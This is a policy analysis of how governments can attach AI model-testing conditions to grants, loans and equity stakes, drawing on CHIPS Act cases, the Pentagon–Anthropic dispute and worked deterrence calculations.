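Jobs are the most obvious reason not to demand full repayment. General Motors still employed thousands of people in Ohio and was helping to build a battery plant near the factory it had closed. Demanding every dollar back might have put those jobs at risk, and voters would have blamed the officials responsible. A missed safety test usually has no visible victims, so officials have even less reason to confront a company over one.

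Enforcing the terms may also cause the funded project to fail. Solyndra received easier terms because of this fear. With Foxconn, the state and local governments had already paid for land, roads and water pipes around the site, which would have been worth much less without a company there.

A government can also come to depend on a firm it funds. Once the military or a hospital system uses a developer's models every day, punishing the developer may hurt the people who rely on those models, and a large developer may know this when it signs the funding agreement.

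Many agencies lack the staff for oversight. In April 2026 companies were still working on 125 milestones, and by July Commerce had 49 factory projects at 24 companies to oversee. A former official told Zhang that "almost everyone" at Commerce who oversaw the chip research centre had left during 2025. Another thought that running the centre's planned work inside the government would take 200 to 300 people, many of them technical experts. Agencies that struggle to inspect a clean room will find it even harder to judge whether an AI model can help someone design a virus.

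A drafter can't remove these pressures but can reduce their effect. If the payment system rejects any request that lacks an evaluator's report, a timid or overworked official enforces the condition by doing nothing. The agreement should also include small penalties that officials would not be afraid to use, such as a 5% cut in the next instalment for a late report. It should reserve clawback of the full amount for false certificates and deliberate releases without testing.

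### When the government changes its mind

A new administration can waive a condition, rewrite it, or keep the programme and spend its money on something else. Intel's release from most of its grant terms was a rewrite. The chip research programme shows the other methods and how little a recipient can do about them.

Natcast's agreement required Commerce to pay every year and whenever Natcast reached certain milestones, and it limited the grounds for termination. The drafters presumably wanted to protect a ten-year programme from politics, but they signed four days before President Trump took office. Lutnick cited those limits as an attempt to "tie future administrations' hands". Zhang reports that the Justice Department had informally suggested to the previous administration that the plan was legal, and later decided that its reasoning had been wrong. Strong termination limits therefore protect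 a programme only if the whole agreement is legally sound. A drafter who expects a hostile successor should get a formal written legal opinion before signing, and should avoid signing in an administration's last week.

Commerce did not always need a legal argument to stop funding a project. In December 2025 it ended a $285 million award for a research institute "for convenience", meaning without accusing the recipient of anything. Officials told GAO that the award did not fit the administration's priorities. In another case, Commerce paid a company $11.3 million for completed milestones and then stopped paying. The company kept completing milestones until it gave up in February 2026. Commerce has since offered research money through a new programme that favours AI, quantum technology and a financial return for the government.

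Under ordinary contract law, a party may stop performing if the other side commits a serious breach first. If an agency stopped paying for completed work, a developer could argue that it no longer had to test its models. The agreement should say that the safety terms continue for as long as the developer keeps the money it has already received, and that the developer's remedy for late payment is interest.

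The agreement can also make a waiver harder to hide:

> Only a written waiver signed by the Secretary releases the Recipient from a term of the Safety Annex. The Agency shall publish each waiver, with its reasons, at least 15 days before it takes effect. A waiver expires after 90 days. No payment, delay or silence by the Agency counts as a waiver.

A future Secretary and the recipient could still agree to delete this clause, but that would probably attract more attention than quietly ignoring a report. The agency could allow a shorter notice period for emergencies, such as when a hospital needs a security fix immediately.

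### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon tried to make Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, drop its own safety limits. The company had signed an agreement with the Pentagon in July 2025 worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

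On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree or be designated a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep dangerous suppliers out of sensitive systems. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours later, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

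The Pentagon argued that the law and elected officials should decide how the military fights, and that no supplier should have a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic had told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. He also wrote that the company might disable or alter a model during a war. Government lawyers later argued that a model is "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't inspect it like hardware. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defended the Pentagon similarly, writing that a vendor's control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty.

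Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. It had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In its view, the government was punishing it for defending these limits in public.

The evidence undercut the Pentagon's claim about sabotage. Anthropic showed, without being contradicted, that it can't access, change or shut down a model after the Pentagon has installed it. It also could not see whether the military was obeying the limits. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic about a possible contract and wrote "we are very close here". The worry about dependence is more reasonable, because a supplier can refuse to provide the next model, and the Pentagon gave itself six months to stop using the current ones.

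Two courts reached opposite results on the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, each under a different statute. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair process. She also found that the company did not fit the first statute's definition of such a risk, although the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second statute. The majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

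The judges in the second case disagreed mainly over motive. The majority held that the statute concerns "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that the statute does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to the rehearing.

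Anthropic had written these limits itself, and they were not a condition of public funding. But if the appeals court's ruling stands, it could affect funding conditions too. Suppose the Commerce Department gives a developer a grant on the condition that nobody uses its model to control weapons until an evaluator has tested it for that purpose. The Pentagon then asks for the model without restrictions. The developer must either break its promise to Commerce or risk having the Pentagon treat it as a security threat. Because Commerce's agreement doesn't bind other departments, Commerce should ask the Pentagon to approve in writing any limit on government use before the developer signs.

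The dispute also shows that a government can threaten a developer with losses much larger than the value of the contract. Anthropic presented evidence that it might lose hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, while the contract was worth at most $200 million. A developer that has accepted public money has even more to lose, since officials can also stop its payments. The funding agreement should therefore bar the agency from withholding money because a developer refuses to remove a safeguard that the Safety Annex requires.

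### Safeguards that don't depend on the agency

Most of the current safeguards on US stakes in companies are weaker than those of the 2008 bank rescue.

| Safeguard | What it would prevent | Current US stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions in a statute | Officials trading the condition away | CHIPS guardrails, but no AI testing |
| Published agreements | Secret waivers and amendments | Intel's is public, several others are secret |
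| Independent audit | Officials ignoring a breach | GAO and Commerce's inspector general |
| Independent trustee | Officials using shares for other purposes | None |
| Special inspector general | Gaps between agencies | None |
| Enforcement by third parties | The agency and firm both staying silent | Limited, mainly shareholder suits |

Fuller disclosure is the easiest improvement because it needs no new law. A Treasury spokesperson says only that agencies report their stakes "in different ways", according to Roytburg, and no budget document shows the rise in the value of the Intel shares. The government could publish one list of all its holdings, with each agreement, amendment and waiver attached. It could withhold prices and trade secrets without hiding the safety terms.

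Commerce's Office of Inspector General says it is responsible for overseeing how the department runs the CHIPS programmes. But since March 2025, the office that monitors the factory awards has been part of the new Investment Accelerator, whose job is to speed up investments of more than $1 billion. Its staff might hesitate to report that one of those investments has gone wrong. GAO is more independent because it works for Congress. It can report that a milestone was abandoned, as it did with Intel, but it can't order Commerce to restore it.

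The special inspector general for the bank rescue oversaw the whole programme, could subpoena documents and had its own criminal investigators. By its own count, its work helped to recover more than $10 billion. A similar office for today's equity stakes could compare deals at Commerce, Defense and Energy, and notice if one department waived a term that another relied on. But a president can remove inspectors general, as Trump did with about 17 of them in January 2025.

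One way to keep politics out of a government's shareholdings is to have independent trustees control the votes, as the US tried in its rescue of the insurer AIG. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion in return for shares with almost 80% of the votes. In January 2009 it placed the shares in a trust, and three trustees controlled the votes on the Treasury's behalf until the trust ended two years later. Members of Congress questioned the trustees' independence because the Fed had chosen them and all three had earlier ties to the Federal Reserve system.

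A trust could hold the government's shares in an AI developer, along with any warrant or golden share that backs a safety condition. AIG's trustees looked after the Treasury's interest as an owner. The trust document here should instead order the trustees to use the warrant whenever an approved evaluator certifies a breach, whatever the effect on the share price. It should also let someone outside the investing department choose the trustees.

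Putting the government's shares in a trust with independent trustees would also reduce suspicion about personal motives, because the president could not tell the trustees how to vote or when to sell. Roytburg reports that accounts in Trump's name began buying Intel shares in March 2026, while his administration controlled the government's stake. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House says his children manage his assets through a trust.

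**Enforcement by others.** Outsiders usually can't sue to enforce a government contract. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let public clinics sue drug companies over price limits the companies had agreed to with the government. Shareholders face obstacles too. A large AIG shareholder persuaded a judge in 2015 that the Fed had no power to demand the company's shares, but an appeals court dismissed the claim two years later because it belonged to AIG itself. The shareholder suing over the Intel deal could face the same problem. Congressional committees led by the opposition can also apply pressure by holding hearings and subpoenaing witnesses (Rami and Griffin, 2026, *Trump backlash adds new risks to the stocks the government owns*).

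The False Claims Act gives employees a stronger tool. A person who knows that a firm lied to get federal money can sue on the government's behalf and usually keep 15% to 30% of what the court awards. The firm can owe three times the government's loss. Drafters can use the Act to enforce safety conditions by requiring a signed safety certificate with every payment request. But the lie has to matter to the government's decision to pay, and the Supreme Court held in 2016 that an agency's habit of paying despite known violations is strong evidence that such violations don't matter to it. An agency that keeps paying after missed tests therefore weakens whistleblowers' cases as well as its own. A Florida judge also ruled in 2024 that these private suits are unconstitutional, although several appeals courts had upheld them.

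A second public signatory may be the best protection a drafter can get without Congress. The village and county around the Foxconn site had their own contract with the company, which guaranteed them property taxes as if the development were worth at least $1.4 billion. The state could renegotiate its own deal with Foxconn without giving up that guarantee. A state that provides land or tax relief for a federally funded data centre could also sign the Safety Annex and gain the right to receive the evaluator's reports and sue over a breach. Commerce and the developer would then need the state's consent to drop the annex.

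## Choosing the form: one case worked through with numbers

In this invented case, a developer gets $2 billion of public money for a data centre and promises to have outsiders test each new model before release. It then finishes a model while a competitor is close behind. Skipping the test would earn it $600 million, but the agency would have a 70% chance of finding out.

The developer breaks its promise if the $600 million gain is larger than what it can expect to lose. Real companies also worry about lawsuits and their reputation, and some would keep the promise anyway. The probabilities are guesses, since nobody has a reliable figure even for how often governments recover money from recipients. The exact results matter less than which terms of the deal change them most.

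### A grant in five instalments

Suppose the agency pays $400 million at a time. If it discovers a breach, there is a 90% chance that it permanently withholds the unpaid money and a 30% chance that it recovers the money already paid. After three instalments, the developer's expected loss is:

0.7 × (0.9 × $800 million + 0.3 × $1.2 billion) = $756 million

While instalments are still due, the developer would lose more by breaking its promise than it would gain. After the last instalment, the clawback is the only penalty left. The expected loss from skipping the test then falls to 0.7 × 0.3 × $2 billion, or $420 million, which is less than the developer would gain by skipping it.

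| Instalments paid | Expected loss from a breach | Does a breach pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,260 million | No |
| 1 | $1,092 million | No |
| 2 | $924 million | No |
| 3 | $756 million | No |
| 4 | $588 million | Yes, just |
| 5 | $420 million | Yes |

Breaching the conditions becomes profitable for the recipient after the fourth instalment, when the agency still holds $400 million. Withholding the last payment is therefore not quite enough to deter a breach. The agency would need to withhold at least $429 million, or 21% of the grant.

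The next table changes one assumption at a time and gives the value at which the developer would break even.

| Assumption | Value used | Break-even after three instalments | Break-even after all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from skipping the test | $600 million | $756 million | $420 million |
| Chance of detection | 70% | 56% | 100% |
| Chance of recovering paid money | 30% | 11% | 43% |
| Chance of withholding unpaid money | 90% | 62% | No unpaid money left |

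Once the agency has paid everything, better monitoring can't solve the problem. Even if the agency caught every breach, the developer would only break even.

The calculation depends on the agency keeping the money for good. If the agency pays once the developer has run the overdue test, the developer loses only the cost of waiting. At 6% interest, a six-month delay in receiving $800 million costs about $24 million. That might be a fair penalty for a late report, but it would not stop a developer from releasing an untested model.

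The calculation also assumes a single release. Suppose the developer expects two releases before the next instalment and earns $1.2 billion by skipping both tests. The agency catches it at least once 91% of the time, so the expected loss is $983 million, and cheating pays again. Once the developer has lost the money, it has no financial reason to test the second model.

### A loan below the market rate

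Now suppose the agency lends the $2 billion for ten years at two percentage points below the market rate, and the developer repays it all at the end. The cheap rate saves the developer $40 million a year. If the agency demands its money back with seven years left, a developer that can borrow elsewhere replaces the loan at the market rate and loses $280 million. (At a 6% discount rate, that is worth about $223 million today.) If the agency uses acceleration half the time it discovers a breach, the expected loss is:

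0.7 × 0.5 × $280 million = $98 million

Skipping the test pays, and it would still pay if the agency caught every breach and always demanded repayment, because $280 million is less than half the gain. With the original probabilities, the loan would have to be more than 12 percentage points below the market rate to deter a breach.

The comparison is a little unfair to loans, because a $2 billion loan at this rate is worth only $400 million to the developer over ten years. The agency would have to lend $10 billion to match the value of the grant. The expected loss with seven years left would then be $490 million, more than under a fully paid grant but still too little.

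Refusing an advance is also a weaker threat when the borrower has other sources of funding. If $800 million were still undrawn with seven years left, the developer would lose only the lower interest rate on that amount, worth $112 million. Fisker's lender had more power because Fisker badly needed the cash.

Tesla's early repayment suggested that a developer might repay the loan just before the release, which would also cost it $280 million in lost subsidy. If the developer would gain more than that by breaking its testing promise, no penalty in the loan agreement, however large, can deter it unless the promise continues after repayment.

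The result changes if nobody else will lend. If a demand for repayment would bankrupt a developer whose shares are worth $5 billion, the shareholders' expected loss is 0.7 × 0.5 × $5 billion, or $1.75 billion, so a breach is unprofitable. It would be unprofitable even if officials demanded repayment in only 18% of the cases they discovered.

But officials might hesitate to go that far, as they did with Solyndra. The threat is also weaker if the company is already in trouble, because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. If the shares were worth $1 billion, the expected loss would be at most $350 million, and the owners might find an early release worth the risk.

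### A 5% stake, with and without a veto

If the government instead spends the $2 billion on a passive 5% stake, the developer loses nothing by skipping the test, and the government gains $30 million as a shareholder.

A veto like the one in the earlier sample clause makes an untested release a breach of the company's charter. The government still has to learn of the release in time and persuade a court to stop it. If it learns of half of all untested releases in advance and stops 80% of those, it stops 40% overall.

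That benefits the public, but the developer still has a reason to try, because its expected gain is $360 million, down from $600 million, and it loses nothing if the attempt fails.

### How a veto can weaken a penalty

After three instalments of the grant, a veto and a financial penalty together can deter less than either alone.

Without a veto, the developer expects to gain $600 million from an untested release and lose $756 million. A veto lowers the expected gain to $360 million. But if the penalty applies only to completed releases, the veto lowers the expected loss even more, to $324 million. Of every 100 attempts, the agency catches 70, and a court stops 40 of those before anything punishable has happened, so only 30 are punished. The developer therefore expects a net gain of $36 million from an attempt.

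The solution is to penalise the attempt. If the developer permanently loses $400 million for starting a release without a certificate, even if a court stops the release, its expected loss rises by $144 million and the attempt is no longer profitable. The agreement has to define an attempt narrowly, for example as an instruction to give customers access, so that the developer is still free to announce a release date while the evaluator is working.

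### A combined design

The calculations suggest a deal with three parts.

**Money held back to the end.** The agency pays $1.2 billion during construction and puts $800 million in an interest-bearing escrow account for ten years. The escrow agent pays it out only if an evaluator has reported on every release. If the account earns two points less than the market rate, the wait costs the developer $16 million a year, which is small compared with the grant, though a company short of cash may still object. Some CHIPS milestones already run to 2033. Escrow also helps when officials are reluctant to withhold money. If escrow made withholding certain, the agency would need to hold back only $367 million to break even, rather than $429 million.

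The parent company promises in a separate covenant to have its models tested for the same ten years. The covenant stays in force after repayment, even if the escrow money is lost. After a first breach, the agency can ask a court to stop further untested releases. If the court does so, a developer that plans to skip two tests can expect to gain only $780 million, because it can skip the second only if nobody catches it skipping the first. Its expected loss is still $983 million, so the plan no longer pays.

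**A narrow veto.** A golden share bars the developer from releasing a model that has not passed, unless a public official consents. The developer loses half of the escrow money if it attempts such a release and all of it if it completes one.

For a single untested release, this design deters a developer that stands to gain up to $780 million, compared with $756 million for the held-back money alone. The veto therefore adds little to the financial deterrent. Its main benefit is that it blocks two in five untested releases, including some by a developer that has misjudged its own interests.

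A court might object to a company losing $400 million over a release that never happened. The agreement should therefore describe the escrow money as payment for a record of tested releases, not as a fine, though this might not settle the matter. The design also weakens when the escrow ends, so a developer might delay releasing an untested model until then. Keeping the money for one more year would give the agency time to find breaches from the final months.

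### Would the developer sign?

The terms also have to be good enough for a developer to accept them and intend to comply. If each test costs the developer $600 million in lost profit, a $2 billion grant covers only three tests. A developer that expects ten releases would either refuse the money or sign intending to cheat.

Most tests should cost much less, because a competitor will not always be close behind. The agency can also reduce the cost by having the evaluator start on a nearly finished version, so that the developer might wait one week after finishing the model instead of four. If that cut the gain from skipping a test from $600 million to $150 million, even a grant already paid in full would deter a breach. Shortening the wait would improve compliance more than a larger penalty would, and would make companies more willing to sign.

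### Public money compared with private capital

The invented developer is small by current standards. If $2 billion buys 5% of it, the company is worth $40 billion. Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). At that valuation, $2 billion would have bought about 0.13% of Anthropic.

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in that offering, the largest in history according to CBS News (*Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). OpenAI reportedly raised another $11 billion in the same month at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026).

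Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, and had committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. A $2 billion grant would cover about 0.2% of those commitments. Lower prices and discounts alone reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, which happens to match the sum that tempts the invented developer.

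A company as large as Anthropic could be more tempted to breach the conditions. If a month's delay cost it 30% of that month's revenue, it would lose about $1.7 billion. To deter a breach worth that much after paying three of five instalments, an agency would need to offer a grant of about $4.5 billion. The Commerce Department has made larger awards to chipmakers. But three such delays would cost the company $5.1 billion, more than the grant, so it would have little reason to accept.

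A grant for a data centre might go to the company that owns it rather than to the AI developer that rents capacity there. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent only $482 million on its own capital projects in the first half of 2026, because it mostly rents computing capacity from other companies. Its seven main contracts total $630 billion, and it can't cancel about 70% of that. The fixed payments give the developer another reason to release models early, since it owes the money whether or not its models sell.

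The big cloud companies are even harder to influence with cash. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest a combined $735 billion to $750 billion in 2026, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). That is roughly $2 billion a day. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives a forecast of about $1.1 trillion for such companies in 2027.

Public money is a larger share of investment in chip factories. Samsung's award of about $4.7 billion was 12.8% of its planned $37 billion investment in Texas, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces CHIPS Incentives Award with Intel* (2024) reports that Intel's original award of $7.865 billion supported nearly $90 billion of expected US investment,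 a share of about 9%. The share for TSMC and Micron has fallen below 4% because both companies increased their investment plans.

Some evidence suggests that this money changed chipmakers' behavior. Samsung and TSMC both postponed production at planned factories while they waited for awards, and TSMC gave uncertainty about the funding as one reason. The Congressional Research Service also cites a working paper that found chip companies hiring in anticipation of subsidies as early as June 2021. But customer demand seems to matter more. TSMC later brought forward its second Arizona factory because of demand for AI chips, while Intel delayed its Ohio factory to 2030, citing its business needs and market demand.

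Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators in 2025 that public funding of "4% or less" of a project's value seemed more appropriate. A smaller share is better value for taxpayers if the company builds the factory anyway, but it leaves the company with less to lose if it breaks a condition. Chipmakers can also claim a 35% tax credit on factories they begin before the end of 2026, and Commerce can't add negotiated terms to that credit. If all of Samsung's $37 billion qualified at that rate, the credit would be worth about $13 billion, nearly three times its award.

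Cash could have the most influence over smaller companies. In July, Commerce offered seven chip technology firms $874 million, including up to $300 million for GlobalFoundries, according to AnySilicon's *U.S. Plans $874 Million Investment in Seven Semiconductor Technology Companies* (2026). The other six could get an average of $96 million, which might decide whether a start-up can build its product. These companies would probably accept strict security conditions, but most have no AI models to test.

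A safety condition backed by cash therefore suits a fairly narrow group, mainly AI developers worth tens of billions of dollars or less and specialised firms such as SandboxAQ. Some of them could build a dangerous model, particularly in biology or chemistry, so the condition would be worth having even though it would not reach the companies with the most capable general models.

To influence those companies, a government would have to offer something they can't easily buy. Tom's Hardware reports that AMD and Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from chip sales in China in return for export licences, which they wouldn't have done for an ordinary grant. For a developer, the equivalent might be early access to electricity, as at the Ohio site. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on short-term computing contracts, which cost much more than its long-term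 ones, so getting a data centre a year sooner could be worth more to it than $2 billion.

### The forms compared

The table scores each form from 0 (no help) to 3 (strong) on the five questions introduced at the start. The scores are judgments for a case where the developer can borrow elsewhere and every form except the passive stake comes with a testing promise.

| Form | Whom does it bind? | What can the government see? | What can it do about a breach? | How long does the power last? | Who can waive it? |
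|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant in instalments | 1: often only a subsidiary | 2: reports and audits | 2: withhold unpaid money | 1: mostly until the last payment | 1: the agency alone |
| Loan or guarantee | 2: the parent often signs too | 3: evidence before each advance, and inspections | 1: a rich borrower can refinance | 1: until repayment | 1: the agency alone |
| Passive stake | 0: nobody has promised anything | 1: little more than the public sees | 0: nothing | 0: the shares last but give no power over releases | 0: there is nothing to waive |
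| Golden share with a narrow veto | 3: the parent, if it issues the share | 2: the evaluator's certificate | 2: stop a release, if it learns in time | 3: until the holder agrees to a change | 2: a separate official, who must publish reasons |
| Combined design | 3: the parent and its affiliates | 3: a report on every release before the escrow pays out | 3: keep the money, go to court or block the release | 2: ten years for the money, longer for the veto | 2: the agency and the veto holder must both agree |
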